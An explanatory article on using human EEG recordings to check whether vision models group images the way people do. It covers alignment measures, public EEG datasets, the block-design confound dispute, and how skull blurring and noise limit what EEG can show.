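# Using EEG responses to check whether a vision model's concepts match human ones

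## What the check is meant to establish

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and produces an output such as a category name or a matching caption. In training, it learns to treat some images as alike and others as different, and its groupings may differ from the ones people would make. To compare the two, researchers need a record of how people respond to the same images. One such record is the electroencephalogram (EEG), which measures voltage changes at the scalp while volunteers look at the images. If the model's internal responses and the EEG responses group the images in similar ways, that is some evidence that the model's categories resemble human ones, though how much depends on what "resemble" means.

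Suppose a network is trained to tell animals from vehicles, using photographs in which the animals mostly stand on grass and the vehicles mostly on grey road, and it learns to classify them by background colour. It is nearly always right on ordinary photographs, so nobody would notice the problem until it was tested on an unusual one, such as a cow in a car park. This network is invented, but *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes accurate image classifiers that use background textures and watermarks, which matter much less to people.

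### Embeddings, concepts and labels

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's embedding at that layer. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) define a representation as a function f that assigns a vector f(x) to every input x. They characterise it by the similarity between each pair of inputs, measured as the inner product ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩. The individual numbers mean little on their own, because rotating the whole space changes them but leaves all the similarities the same.

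A vision model's embeddings contain no words. When researchers credit the model with the concept "animal", they mean that something measurable in its embeddings goes up for animals and down for other things. It may be a single unit, a direction, or a dimension that they extract afterwards. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) extracted dimensions from 162 models using 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they computed the similarity of every pair of photographs, then broke the resulting table of similarities down into 50 dimensions on which each photograph has a score of zero or more. Some dimensions grouped photographs of animals or food, others grouped photographs by a colour or texture, and many made no sense to human raters.

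*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) extracted a dictionary of 32,000 concepts from DINOv2, a widely used vision model that learns from images without labels. Some of the concepts that matter for classification have no English noun. These "Elsewhere" concepts are active everywhere in the picture except on the target object.

The dimensions still need labels, which people can supply by looking at the images that score highest on each one and naming what they have in common. Automatic methods can do this at scale, and *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) surveys several: Network Dissection searches a set of images with human-made labels, CLIP-Dissect takes its descriptions from CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions), and MAIA has a language model run small experiments on the unit being labelled. In the background-colour network, the top images for the crucial dimension would all show both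 animals and grass, and a person would label it "animal". A labelling model that learned from similar photographs might well choose the same label, so its agreement would add little evidence that the label is right.

A label is faithful if it captures what a unit really does, and *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers probabilistic guarantees of faithfulness. But a label can look faithful under several tests and still mislead, as Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) show in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They used 4.7 million human answers to an odd-one-out task, in which people see three images and pick the one that fits least. They also simulated 20 million such choices from VGG-16, an older image classifier. They derived 68 dimensions from the human choices and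 70 from the network's.

Comparing the network's animal dimension with the human one revealed a mismatch that the interpretability tools had missed. Some pictures of animals scored very low on the network's dimension, while pictures of cages and mesh scored high. The network's dimensions had looked sensible when examined with the tools alone. Heatmaps highlighted the right parts of the image, pictures generated to maximise a dimension fitted its label, and changes to colour, shape or background mostly had the expected effects.

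### What an outside reference has to offer

A useful reference must be independent of the model. If the labels come from the model itself, or from a similar model trained on the same photographs, a shared mistake looks like confirmation. Human brain responses are independent of the model when they are recorded, though later processing can compromise that independence.

The reference must also be reliable, meaning that much of its variation would recur if the researchers repeated the measurement. A noisy reference will match even a good model poorly.

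The EEG reference must also bear on the concept in question, which is easier to overlook. Brain responses could separate bright images from dark ones with perfect reliability without distinguishing animals from anything else. Worse, if every animal in the image set stands on grass, a difference in brain response between animals and vehicles may reflect the animals or the green background. The reference then has the same ambiguity as the model.

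Odd-one-out answers are already a reference of this kind. One reason to use EEG as well is that these answers show only a person's final choice. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that in a sizable fraction of cases, people and VGG-16 made the same choice based on quite different dimensions. EEG records the brain's response as it unfolds, without asking the person for any judgement.

### From picture to voltage

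When a picture appears, signals travel from the eye to the visual cortex at the back of the head. When large groups of neurons there are active together, their small electrical effects add up to a voltage that electrodes on the scalp can detect, usually measured in microvolts. The skull and the tissue around the brain smear the signal, so each electrode picks up a mixture from many places, and the recording shows when activity happened much more precisely than where. A cap with 64 electrodes and 1,000 samples a second yields 64,000 numbers for one second of looking at one picture. The recording also includes the effects of blinks, muscle tension and unrelated brain activity, so researchers show each picture many times and average the responses.

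*Do Models See in Line with Human Vision?* (2026) compared EEG with large vision-language models, which take both images and text. It found that the two corresponded most closely between 100 and 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and markedly less before and after that. The correspondence appeared first over the occipital region, at the back of the head, and then spread forward. The models' middle layers matched the EEG best.

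The signals that reach the scalp are also a biased sample of brain activity. *Aligning What EEG Can See* (2026) points out that fine visual detail produces weak EEG responses that noise easily swamps. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, warn that indirect measures such as EEG can distort or enhance features relative to what is available in the brain. So a distinction that is missing from the EEG may still be present in the person. In the running example, the difference between a large green area and a large grey one is coarse, so it is more likely to come through than the fine texture of fur. EEG could therefore make the background look more important to people than it is.

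There are three common ways to set such recordings beside a model:

- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) builds a table for each system, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), which gives the difference between its responses to every pair of images. Researchers then correlate the two tables, so that no electrode ever has to correspond to a particular unit.
- An encoding model is a fitted mapping, usually linear, that predicts the EEG response from the model's embedding. Its accuracy on images left out of the fitting is the model's neural predictivity.
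- An EEG decoder works in the opposite direction: it takes EEG as input and gives out a category or an image embedding. Many decoders learn to reproduce CLIP's final-layer embeddings, although *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that intermediate layers make better targets. Either way, the decoder has learned from a vision model, and its output is no longer a purely human reference.

### Three things a match could mean

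"The model matches people" can be a claim about distinctions, about distances or about features.

The claim about distinctions is the most modest. It holds if a simple readout, typically a weighted sum, can separate animals from vehicles in the embeddings, and another can separate them in the EEG. The background-colour network passes this test easily because a green background in an ordinary photograph usually indicates an animal rather than a vehicle.

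A claim about distances is stronger than one about distinctions, because it also requires pairs of images that are far apart for the model to be far apart in the human response. Muttenthaler and colleagues give an example where the claim about distinctions holds but the claim about distances fails. One system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the reverse. Regression would score the two as identical, because each signal is fully recoverable from both, while RSA would score them as very dissimilar.

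It is worth putting numbers on this. Give each system 100 neurons that take the value +1 or −1, let A be animal versus vehicle and B large versus small, and take one image of each of the four combinations. In the system that favours A, two images that differ only in A have a squared distance of 99 × 4 = 396, two that differ only in B have a squared distance of 4, and two that differ in both have 400. In the other system the 396 and the 4 change places. Over the six pairs of images, the correlation between the two sets of squared distances comes out at about −0.48, for systems that carry exactly the same information. (That is without noise. In a real recording, a signal confined to 1% of the neurons might be impossible to recover, and then regression would tell them apart as well.)

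The reverse implication is safer, but only when the distances match perfectly. The two sets of responses would then differ by at most a shift, a rotation or a reflection, and any linear readout would carry over. Real scores are far from perfect. In the odd-one-out work, the correlation between the human and VGG-16 similarity tables was 0.55, and in that same comparison cages counted towards "animal".

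People usually care most about the claim about features, which is that model and person depend on the same properties of the image. The background-colour network fails here, because its embedding of a cow in a car park moves towards the trucks, while a person still sees a cow. But the failure is visible only if the test images include such a picture. On ordinary photographs the network may do well on distances too, because it places pictures of grass close together and animals are mostly photographed on grass. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that natural photographs confound features such as shape and texture, which can lead researchers to overestimate the agreement between systems that use different ones. A high score from RSA, an encoding model or a decoder therefore doesn't establish the claim about features unless the choice of images, or some further control, rules out a match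 that comes from different features.

### Why expect a match at all

Brains and vision models are physically very different, so they won't necessarily agree. The most ambitious argument for expecting agreement is the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that as networks become more capable, their embeddings converge on a shared statistical model of the world that produced the data. They reason that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options, and that larger networks are more likely to reach the best of those that remain. They compared 78 vision models by listing each image's nearest neighbours in two models and counting the overlap, and found that models that did well on more tasks were more alike. The argument extends to brains because they face much the same problem of extracting structure from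 images, and so should arrive at similar representations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes this extension explicit by treating images, text and brain activity as three projections of one reality.

Researchers now disagree about how far the models converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with the width and depth of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. They corrected for this by shuffling which inputs go together and measuring the score that chance alone produces. After this correction, agreement about which items are neighbours remained, but the trend in global similarity largely disappeared.

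Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then enlarged the pool of image-caption pairs from 1,024 to 15 million. The overlap between an image model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and they concluded that the two kinds of model share coarse categories but not the finer organisation. In the latest paper, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) partly counter that conclusion, though they consider global convergence an open question. A bigger pool makes the test stricter because the ten nearest neighbours are closer, and the correction for chance can itself remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best-matching pair of layers.

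It is still reasonable to expect a capable vision model to place animals near other animals, but the background-colour network also passes at that level. Convergence among models is weak evidence about people if the models were trained on the same photographs. For example, ten networks trained on the same pictures of cows in fields could all learn to detect grass instead of cows. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection, that without some criterion for what a representation is about, a spurious correlation can pass for a genuine one.

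Direct evidence from brains is more useful, but mixed. Mahner, Lam and colleagues scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared across their 162 models. Human raters could interpret most of the widely shared dimensions, often as object concepts. Models with more of these dimensions were better at predicting human odd-one-out choices (r = 0.76) and neural activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex (r = 0.74), an area important for recognising objects. Accuracy on the human choices was modest, though. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of them, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

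Linsley and colleagues give the main reason to doubt that vision models and people use the same features. Models predicted inferior temporal responses better as their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test, rose to about 70%, but beyond that point the fit got worse. The same reversal appeared when they compared the image regions that people mark as important with the regions that drive a model's decision. That comparison concerns features directly, and it suggests that high accuracy is no reason to assume a model's features match human ones. It is reasonable to expect a good vision model to match people on broad object categories, but a match on features has to be shown case by case.

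All of this evidence is about things people can see. The photographs in both studies of model dimensions come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object, and Mahner, Lam and colleagues list even complex scenes as a next step. Researchers also look for directions in language models that correspond to honesty, but EEG responses to pictures of cows and trucks cannot check those directions, because honesty is not something a photograph can show. Checking them would require different stimuli, such as sentences or described situations, and a separate argument that the scalp response reflects honesty rather than, say, sentence length.

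## Choosing the EEG recordings and the images

The choice of EEG recordings limits what a researcher can conclude from a match. Public data is usually enough, and three datasets suit the purpose. All three take their images from THINGS, the database that also supplied the photographs for the studies of model dimensions.

Grootswagers, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Human EEG recordings for 1,854 concepts presented in rapid serial visual presentation*, covered many kinds of object. In their dataset, THINGS-EEG, 50 people each saw 22,248 pictures, twelve of each kind of object, in a session of about an hour. Gifford, Dwivedi and colleagues (2022), in *A large and rich EEG dataset for modeling human visual object recognition*, collected more data from each person. Their dataset, THINGS-EEG2, has ten people who each came for four sessions and saw fewer pictures many more times. Xu, Bruzadin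 Nunes and colleagues (2025), in *Alljoined-1.6M*, ran nearly the same experiment as THINGS-EEG2 on 20 people with a consumer headset. The headset cost about $2,200, compared with their estimate of about $60,000 for the THINGS-EEG2 equipment.

| Dataset | People | Pictures each person saw | Pace | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS-EEG | 50 | 22,248 once, 200 others 12 times | 10 a second | 64 electrodes, research-grade |
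| THINGS-EEG2 | 10 | 16,540 four times, 200 others 80 times | 5 a second | 64 electrodes, research-grade |
| Alljoined-1.6M | 20 | The THINGS-EEG2 pictures, about as often | 5 a second | 32 electrodes, consumer headset |

Alljoined-1.6M has 1.6 million trials, about twice as many as THINGS-EEG2, and Xu and colleagues called it the largest public EEG dataset on visual cognition when it was released. But its cheaper headset produces noisier recordings. ENIGMA, a program that identifies which of the 200 test pictures a person saw, was right 27.6% of the time on THINGS-EEG2 but only 6% of the time on Alljoined-1.6M. Another program, ATM-S, fell from about 30% to 0.5%, the rate expected from guessing. The smaller number of electrodes explains only part of the gap, since the benefit of adding electrodes tailed off after 24. If a vision model fails to match the Alljoined-1.6M recordings, the headset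 could easily be the reason. THINGS-EEG2 remains a standard choice, and *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) uses it to compare vision models.

### Five pictures a second

In THINGS-EEG2, participants see each picture for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for another 100 milliseconds, a method called rapid serial visual presentation. The pictures come in sequences of 20. After each sequence, participants have up to two seconds to blink and report whether Buzz Lightyear, a cartoon character, was among the pictures. This task is unrelated to the other objects and is only there to keep participants watching. They answered correctly 99.55% of the time.

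Each session began with four runs of test pictures, followed by 15 runs of training pictures. By the end, every participant had seen 16,540 training pictures 4 times each and 200 test pictures 80 times each, which makes 82,160 trials. The training set has many more pictures because fitting an encoding model or a decoder requires variety, while the test pictures are repeated more often because scoring it requires low noise. If the noise is independent from one showing to the next, averaging n showings reduces it by a factor of √n, which is about 9 for a test picture and 2 for a training picture.

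The fast pace makes this many trials possible. At five pictures a second, each person's 82,160 trials take about four and a half hours of viewing. At one picture every three seconds, they would take 68 hours.

The main drawback is that responses to successive pictures overlap. Gifford and colleagues extract a stretch of EEG for each picture, from 200 milliseconds before it appears to 800 milliseconds after, and three more pictures appear within that stretch. The averaged recordings show a peak every 200 milliseconds. The EEG begins to reflect a picture about 60 milliseconds after it appears, so the response to the next picture begins at about 260 milliseconds, and the two are mixed from then on. The overlap also affects the baseline, the average voltage over the 200 milliseconds before each picture, which the researchers subtract before analysis. For most pictures, the brain was still responding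 to the previous one during that time.

Shuffling the pictures gives each one different neighbours at different showings, which keeps the overlap between neighbouring pictures' EEG responses from favouring any particular model. The neighbours' responses largely cancel out over 80 showings, but much less over four.

Masking is a separate problem that averaging can't fix. Each new picture interrupts the processing of the one before it, so part of the normal response never takes place. Grootswagers and colleagues, whose pictures came twice as fast, warn that their data do not capture the full response to each image, and that memories and emotions may not have time to arise. Xu and colleagues traced which parts of the EEG ENIGMA's output depended on, and found almost the same early activity at the back of the head for animals, tools, food and household items. They concluded that the program relied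 almost entirely on low-level visual cues, partly because the pictures were shown so quickly.

If a vision model matches such recordings for only the first 250 milliseconds, the pace at which the pictures were shown is therefore one possible reason. These recordings would also be a poor test of a concept that takes longer to process, such as whether an object is dangerous. Later responses could be studied in THINGS-MEG, which *MindAlign* (2026) sets beside THINGS-EEG2. It contains magnetic recordings of brain activity from only four people, who saw the same 22,248 pictures as in THINGS-EEG but at a slower pace.

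### One picture per concept

The 80 showings of each test picture make the responses to them the most reliable data in THINGS-EEG2, but the test set has only one picture for each of its 200 concepts. If the only antelope is a tawny animal on dry grass, the average of 80 responses measures the response to that picture very well, but nobody can tell how much of it is due to "antelope" and how much to a tawny shape on dry grass. Separating the two would require pictures of other antelopes, since more showings of the same picture would not help.

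Broad concepts are easier to test. Each THINGS concept belongs to one of 27 higher-level categories, such as animal, food or clothing, and Gifford and colleagues kept the proportions of these categories the same in the training and test sets. The test set has an average of about seven pictures per category. That is enough to check whether the responses to animals resemble one another, although with so few pictures a shared background could skew the result.

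For narrower concepts, a researcher can use the training pictures. There are ten per concept, so a person's 40 responses to "antelope" average over different antelopes. THINGS-EEG has twelve pictures per concept and 50 people, giving 600 responses per concept. Grootswagers and colleagues regard this variety as a built-in control, because a visual quirk of one picture will not carry over to the other eleven. It does not control for quirks that all twelve share. They mention that the concepts in THINGS differ in average brightness, so a model that sorted pictures by brightness could still partly match the EEG responses.

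*The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) shows that a decoder can also score too high by recognising individual pictures without learning anything general about their classes. Kilgallen and colleagues re-examined a dataset in which ten people saw 72 pictures from six classes, 72 times each. Of the 19 papers that had decoded classes from it, 18 appeared to have trained and tested their decoders on responses to the same pictures. Kilgallen and colleagues tested each trained decoder on new responses to the pictures used in training and on responses to new pictures. They estimate that the published accuracies were too high by between 4.46% and 7.42%. The decoders also appeared to learn made-up categories whose pictures had nothing meaningful in common.

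Kilgallen and colleagues list THINGS-EEG2 among the datasets prone to this error. Its standard split avoids the problem because no concept appears in both the training and the test set. But the problem returns if a researcher who wants only the cleanest data trains a decoder on 40 showings of each test picture and tests it on the other 40.

### Whose concepts are they?

The ten participants in THINGS-EEG2 were healthy adults with a mean age of 28.5, and eight were women. The THINGS-EEG participants were University of Sydney undergraduates aged 17 to 30, about half of whom were not native English speakers. Alljoined-1.6M has the widest age range, from 23 to 63, but Xu and colleagues picked its 20 participants from a pool of 48 for their high scores and engagement.

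Showing each image more times reduces the noise in each participant's data but provides no information about people who weren't tested. Suppose all ten participants in THINGS-EEG2 show some effect. University volunteers aren't a random sample of humanity, but even if these ten were, the share of people with the effect could be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. If all participants in a group of 50 showed it, the lower limit would be about 94%.

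How much the participants' age and background matter depends on the concept. Older people and people in other countries very likely also separate animals from vehicles, but upbringing plausibly makes more difference for properties such as "edible" or "valuable". The list of concepts is also biased, since THINGS includes only things that have a name in English. A match with THINGS-EEG2 is strictly a match with a few young adults, so generalizing it to humans requires an argument that fits the concept.

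### The block-design dispute

In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could identify which of 40 object classes a person was looking at from half a second of EEG, with 82.9% accuracy. Guessing would give 2.5%, and the earlier work they used for comparison had reached 29% on 12 classes. They then trained an image classifier on features taken from the EEG, and presented this as a way to transfer human visual abilities to machines. If the result had held up, EEG would have been an excellent reference for checking a vision model's categories.

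The problem was the order of the pictures. Six people saw 50 pictures of each class in a single 25-second block, followed by ten seconds of blank screen before the next class. The team then split the responses within each block into training and test data, so each test response came from the same 25 seconds as about 40 training responses. The voltage at the scalp drifts slowly for reasons unrelated to vision, such as changes in the skin, so recordings made close together in time look alike. A network could therefore learn to recognise the block and infer the class from it.

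Li, Johansen and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*. On the original data, classifiers did well even with a single randomly chosen time sample, which can't show how a visual response changes over time. When the researchers trained classifiers on five people and tested them on the sixth, accuracy fell to chance.

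The researchers also recorded six new people looking at the same pictures. Accuracy was high when they showed the classes in blocks and at chance when they shuffled them. They then gave all the pictures in each block of the shuffled recordings the same false label. Accuracy rose to nearly 100%, although the labels were unrelated to what people had seen.

Li and colleagues also learned that the original team had never applied the filter its paper described. When they removed the slow fluctuations from the original data, the original network's accuracy dropped from about 93% in their rerun to about 32%. Finally, they trained the image classifier on random codes instead of EEG features. It did at least as well, so the EEG features had contributed nothing to its performance.

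The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They conceded that drift had inflated the 83% figure but denied that it explained the whole result. When they kept only fast activity between 55 and 95 cycles a second, a newer network still reached about 50% on the block data.

They also tested whether the blank screens between blocks were recognisable, as they should be if drift identified the blocks. Their classifiers assigned the blank screens to one of the two neighbouring classes only 4% to 9% of the time, when guessing would give 5%. They blamed Li and colleagues' recording method, which used sessions of over 23 minutes with no reported breaks, compared with about 4 minutes in the original. They argued that bored participants would stop responding to the pictures, leaving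 little but drift in the recordings. In their own shuffled recordings, average accuracy on false block labels was no more than 19.6% after filtering, while Li and colleagues had reached 53.3% on theirs with the same type of classifier.

With the true labels, however, their shuffled recordings also gave chance accuracy. Palazzo and colleagues attribute this to the shuffling, arguing that responses to successive pictures overlap and that people notice a category less when it keeps changing. They may be right, but the block recordings are still their only evidence that the network could decode the class.

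Filtering is a weak defence of those recordings because, as Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues point out in *Confounds in the Data*, the mix of frequencies in EEG also changes slowly. A fast rhythm may be slightly stronger during one block than during the next, and a filter that removes slow voltages leaves that difference in place. They found that the newer network also performed at chance on shuffled trials. Class information can also leak between runs. When a person sits through two runs with the classes in the same order, a classifier trained on the first can do better than chance on the second, because the time since the start of the run predicts the class. With a different order, accuracy fell back to chance.

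*Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, by Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, later used a much larger set of shuffled recordings. One man looked at 40,000 pictures, 1,000 from each of 40 classes, over ten sessions. Each picture stayed up for two seconds, followed by a one-second gap, which largely answers the objection about overlap. The objection about boredom still partly applies because the runs lasted 20 minutes, although the averaged EEG showed a clear visual response in every run. The best of eight classifiers reached 7% accuracy, while the original network scored 2.2% and the newer one 2.5%. When telling only two classes apart, the best classifier reached 70.8% on its easiest pair, where guessing gives 50%.

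An accuracy of 7% is nearly three times chance, so a single response contains some information about the class, but very little. This matters less for the check, because comparisons with a vision model normally use averaged responses. The dispute also covers averaged responses. Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023), in *Still an Ineffective Method With supertrials/ERPs*, averaged responses within each class on data without the block problem, and found that some methods beat chance but the original team's did not. The original team called that evaluation "ineffective and unfair" in their *Rebuttal to "Comments on 'Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning'"* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2024).

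Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, tested what drift can do by itself by putting an EEG cap on ten watermelons and recording each for more than an hour. They cut the recordings into 40 "classes" that followed the timing of the disputed experiment, and a simple network identified the right class 88.8% of the time. Drift can evidently produce the disputed score of 82.9% without any brain, so that score is not usable evidence about how people categorise objects. The watermelon experiment does not show how much of the 50% that remained after filtering was also drift, but no shuffled recording has yet produced a score close to that for single responses to 40 classes.

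Comparisons of similarity structure have the same weakness as decoders. In blocked recordings, pictures from one class get similar EEG responses partly because they were shown close together in time, so a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) computed from the recordings would separate the classes clearly. Any model that groups pictures by class, including the background-colour network, would match that RDM. It would also match an RDM computed from the signals recorded from the watermelons.

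Researchers still use blocked data. *BrainFocus* (Peng, Lu and Chen, 2026) builds on EEG-ImageNet, which contains recordings of 16 people viewing 4,000 pictures in 80 categories. The dataset's creators grouped the pictures by category to make viewing less tiring. Their paper *CrossPT-EEG* (2024) reports that, as a result, classifiers did markedly better on the first few test pictures of a block, which came soonest after the training pictures. It recommends training on the earlier part of each block and testing on the later part. This reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it, because both parts still belong to the same block.

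### What to look for in a dataset

Researchers should check the order of the pictures first, because no later analysis can repair a bad one. The classes should be mixed, the order should change from run to run, and each class should appear equally often in every run. In the recordings of 40,000 pictures, each run of 400 contained exactly ten pictures from each class, so the time of a response did not indicate its class. Training and test data should also have no pictures or single-class blocks in common. Xu, Wang and colleagues say that researchers should never split a continuous recording with one label between training and test data.

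A good test set has several pictures of each concept. Fifty concepts with four pictures each would take as long to record as the 200 single pictures in THINGS-EEG2, and would let a researcher test whether four different antelopes evoke a common response. It would be better still to vary the usual pairings of object and background, with some animals on roads and some vehicles on grass.

It also helps if the creators release the raw recordings with the time at which each picture appeared. Anyone can then repeat the test with false labels by giving all the pictures in each block the same arbitrary label, training a decoder on some of the responses and checking whether it can predict the labels of the rest. If it can, the recordings carry information about time that will raise the decoder's score when the training and test data are split carelessly.

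Among the public datasets, THINGS-EEG2 is the best starting point for questions about particular pictures and broad categories. THINGS-EEG is better for narrow concepts such as "antelope", if the concept does not depend on late stages of processing. Alljoined-1.6M is useful for checking whether a match also appears in other people, though not finding it in that dataset is only weak evidence against the match.

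## Measuring how much the EEG signal can tell

A vision model's score against EEG depends on the recordings as well as on the model. Even a perfect copy of a participant's visual system would score well below 1 on THINGS-EEG2, because the recordings are noisy. Researchers can estimate that noise by showing the same picture repeatedly, and then allow for it. Some brain activity never reaches the scalp, which is harder to allow for because the recordings don't show what is missing.

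### How the skull blurs the signal

The smearing of the signal on its way to the scalp is known as volume conduction. Currents from active neurons spread out through the tissue, especially at the skull, which conducts poorly, so each electrode records a weighted sum of the activity in many patches of cortex:

vᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼsⱼ + noise

Here vᵢ is the voltage at electrode i and sⱼ is the activity of patch j. The weight aᵢⱼ depends on the distance and tissue between the electrode and the patch, and on which way the patch's neurons point. Deep structures have tiny weights. Neighbouring electrodes have similar weights, so they record much the same mixture.

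*A High-Speed Visual BCI Based on Hybrid Frequency–Phase–Space Encoding* measured this overlap with 66 closely spaced electrodes over the back of the head while people looked at flickering targets. The correlation between pairs of electrodes averaged 0.70 and fell with distance, so the 66 electrodes provide far fewer than 66 independent measurements.

Estimates of EEG's spatial resolution vary widely. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts it at roughly one centimetre or more, an area that contains millions of neurons. *Preventing (impulsive) errors* gives 9 to 10 centimetres for unprocessed EEG, more than half the length of the brain, and 2 to 3 centimetres after a correction called the surface Laplacian. This correction roughly subtracts the average signal of the neighbouring electrodes from each electrode's signal, leaving only the local part. Even at a resolution of one centimetre,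 EEG cannot separate small neighbouring areas of the visual cortex.

More electrodes help up to a point. Earlier work estimated that a spacing of 20 to 30 millimetres captures all the detail that reaches the scalp, but according to *Very high density EEG elucidates spatiotemporal aspects of early visual processing*, the true limit is not well understood. In the flicker recordings, maps of the response lost detail as the electrodes became sparser. *The Cost of Simplicity* (2025) found that sets of 16 to 32 electrodes preserved the surface pattern of a well-known brain response but obscured its deeper sources. ENIGMA, the picture-identifying program, gained little from more than 24 electrodes, but it relied on early activity at the back of the head, which probably depends little on deep sources.

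Volume conduction also affects timing, which is supposed to be EEG's strength. *Spatial and temporal resolutions of EEG* (Burle, Spieser and colleagues, 2015) uses simulations to show that mixing several sources distorts the time course at each electrode. If one patch of cortex peaks at 100 milliseconds and another at 140, an electrode that records both may show a single peak at 120, when neither patch is at its peak. It is therefore risky to conclude much from a 20-millisecond difference between the times when two models best match the EEG.

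A blurred signal can still carry a lot of information, because different pictures produce different mixtures. In *Linking retinal sampling in neural encoding models to temporal profiles*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered some information about which part of a picture people were responding to. They predicted EEG responses from an image classifier's embeddings of either the centre of each picture or everything around it. At the rearmost electrode, the surroundings explained more of the earliest response, and the centre explained more from about 120 milliseconds.

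### The same pictures recorded with other instruments

Recording the same people with other instruments can show what EEG misses. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that accompany the brain's currents, and the skull distorts these much less than it distorts voltages. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen. It can resolve activity at the scale of millimetres, but the oxygen changes take several seconds to peak.

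Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared EEG, MEG and fMRI directly in *A large-scale MEG and EEG dataset for object recognition in naturalistic scenes*. They had already recorded fMRI from 30 people looking at photographs from ImageNet. They then recorded MEG from the same people, and EEG from 19 of them, using the same photographs. For each instrument, they averaged the responses to each of 1,000 categories and computed an RDM. For fMRI, they used responses from the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects.

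The EEG and MEG tables both resembled the fMRI table, but EEG was closer to it in the first 300 milliseconds and MEG was closer after 400. MEG was also better than EEG at separating faces from other objects from about 250 milliseconds. Part of the reason may be that EEG is more sensitive to neurons on the crests of the cortex's folds, while MEG is more sensitive to neurons in the walls. But the comparison favoured MEG, since it used 108 MEG sensors and only 16 EEG electrodes, and more people took part in the MEG sessions. If a vision model matches EEG early and then stops matching, the late EEG may simply contain less information about objects.

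*Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2025) compares signal quality across eight public datasets, including THINGS-EEG and THINGS-EEG2. Banville and colleagues trained decoders to predict a picture's DINOv2 embedding from a single brain response. After roughly matching the amount of training data, they scored the decoders by the correlation between predicted and actual embeddings. They also estimated how many responses from one person a decoder needs to reach a correlation of 0.01, their threshold for doing better than chance.

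| Instrument | Correlation, simple linear decoder | Responses needed to reach 0.01 | Estimated cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 0.018 to 0.033 | 4,900 to 5,000 | $263 |
| MEG | 0.057 | 2,300 | $550 |
| fMRI, 3 tesla | 0.075 to 0.126 | 123 to 522 | $935 |
| fMRI, 7 tesla | 0.238 | 57 | $1,093 |

(Tesla is a unit of magnetic field strength, and stronger scanners give finer and cleaner images.)

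These figures make EEG look worse than it is in one respect. The datasets use different pictures and show them at different rates, from ten a second in THINGS-EEG to one every ten seconds in one of the fMRI datasets. A faster rate makes each response worse but allows many more responses. For the same number of hours, THINGS-EEG2 did about as well as MEG and one of the 3-tesla fMRI datasets. Still, a single EEG response contains very little information about the picture, so useful results depend almost entirely on combining many responses.

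### Removing noise and averaging it out

Blinks and tense muscles often produce larger voltages at the scalp than the brain's response to a picture, and mains electricity adds steady interference at 50 or 60 cycles a second. Researchers can remove some of this noise before they average the recordings.

Karapetian, Lenders and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the temporal dynamics and modeling of mid-level feature representations in humans*, describe a typical cleaning procedure. They filtered out the mains hum, then removed eye and muscle signals using independent component analysis, which splits a recording into sources that vary independently. To correct for noise that electrodes share, they estimated a table Σ of how much the noise at each electrode varies and how it varies with the noise at other electrodes. They based this estimate on the differences between repeated responses to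 the same picture, which should come only from noise. They then multiplied each response by Σ^(−1/2), after which the estimated noise has the same variance at every electrode and is uncorrelated between electrodes.

Gifford and colleagues used the same normalisation for THINGS-EEG2, but relied on the pauses for blinking and on averaging instead of removing eye and muscle signals separately.

Since averaging n showings reduces independent noise by a factor of √n, it is easy to calculate how reliable the average is. Suppose the responses to different pictures have a true variance of 1 and each single response also contains noise with a variance of 40. Averaging divides the noise variance by n, so the reliability, as a share of the total variance, is

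1 / (1 + 40/n) = n / (n + 40).

For a single response this is 0.02. It is 0.09 for the 4 showings of each training picture in THINGS-EEG2 and 0.67 for the 80 showings of each test picture. Reaching 0.90 would take 360 showings of each picture. For 200 pictures at five a second, that is four hours of viewing, nearly as much as each participant did for the entire dataset.

The noise variance of 40 is invented but realistic for the strongest part of the response. In THINGS-EEG2, the best predictions from vision models reached a correlation of 0.67 with averages of 40 showings, about 110 milliseconds after the picture appeared. A prediction's expected correlation with an average cannot exceed the square root of the average's reliability, so the reliability must have been at least 0.67², or 0.45. The noise variance was therefore at most about 50 times the signal variance. At other times the signal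 is weaker, and the ratio may be much higher.

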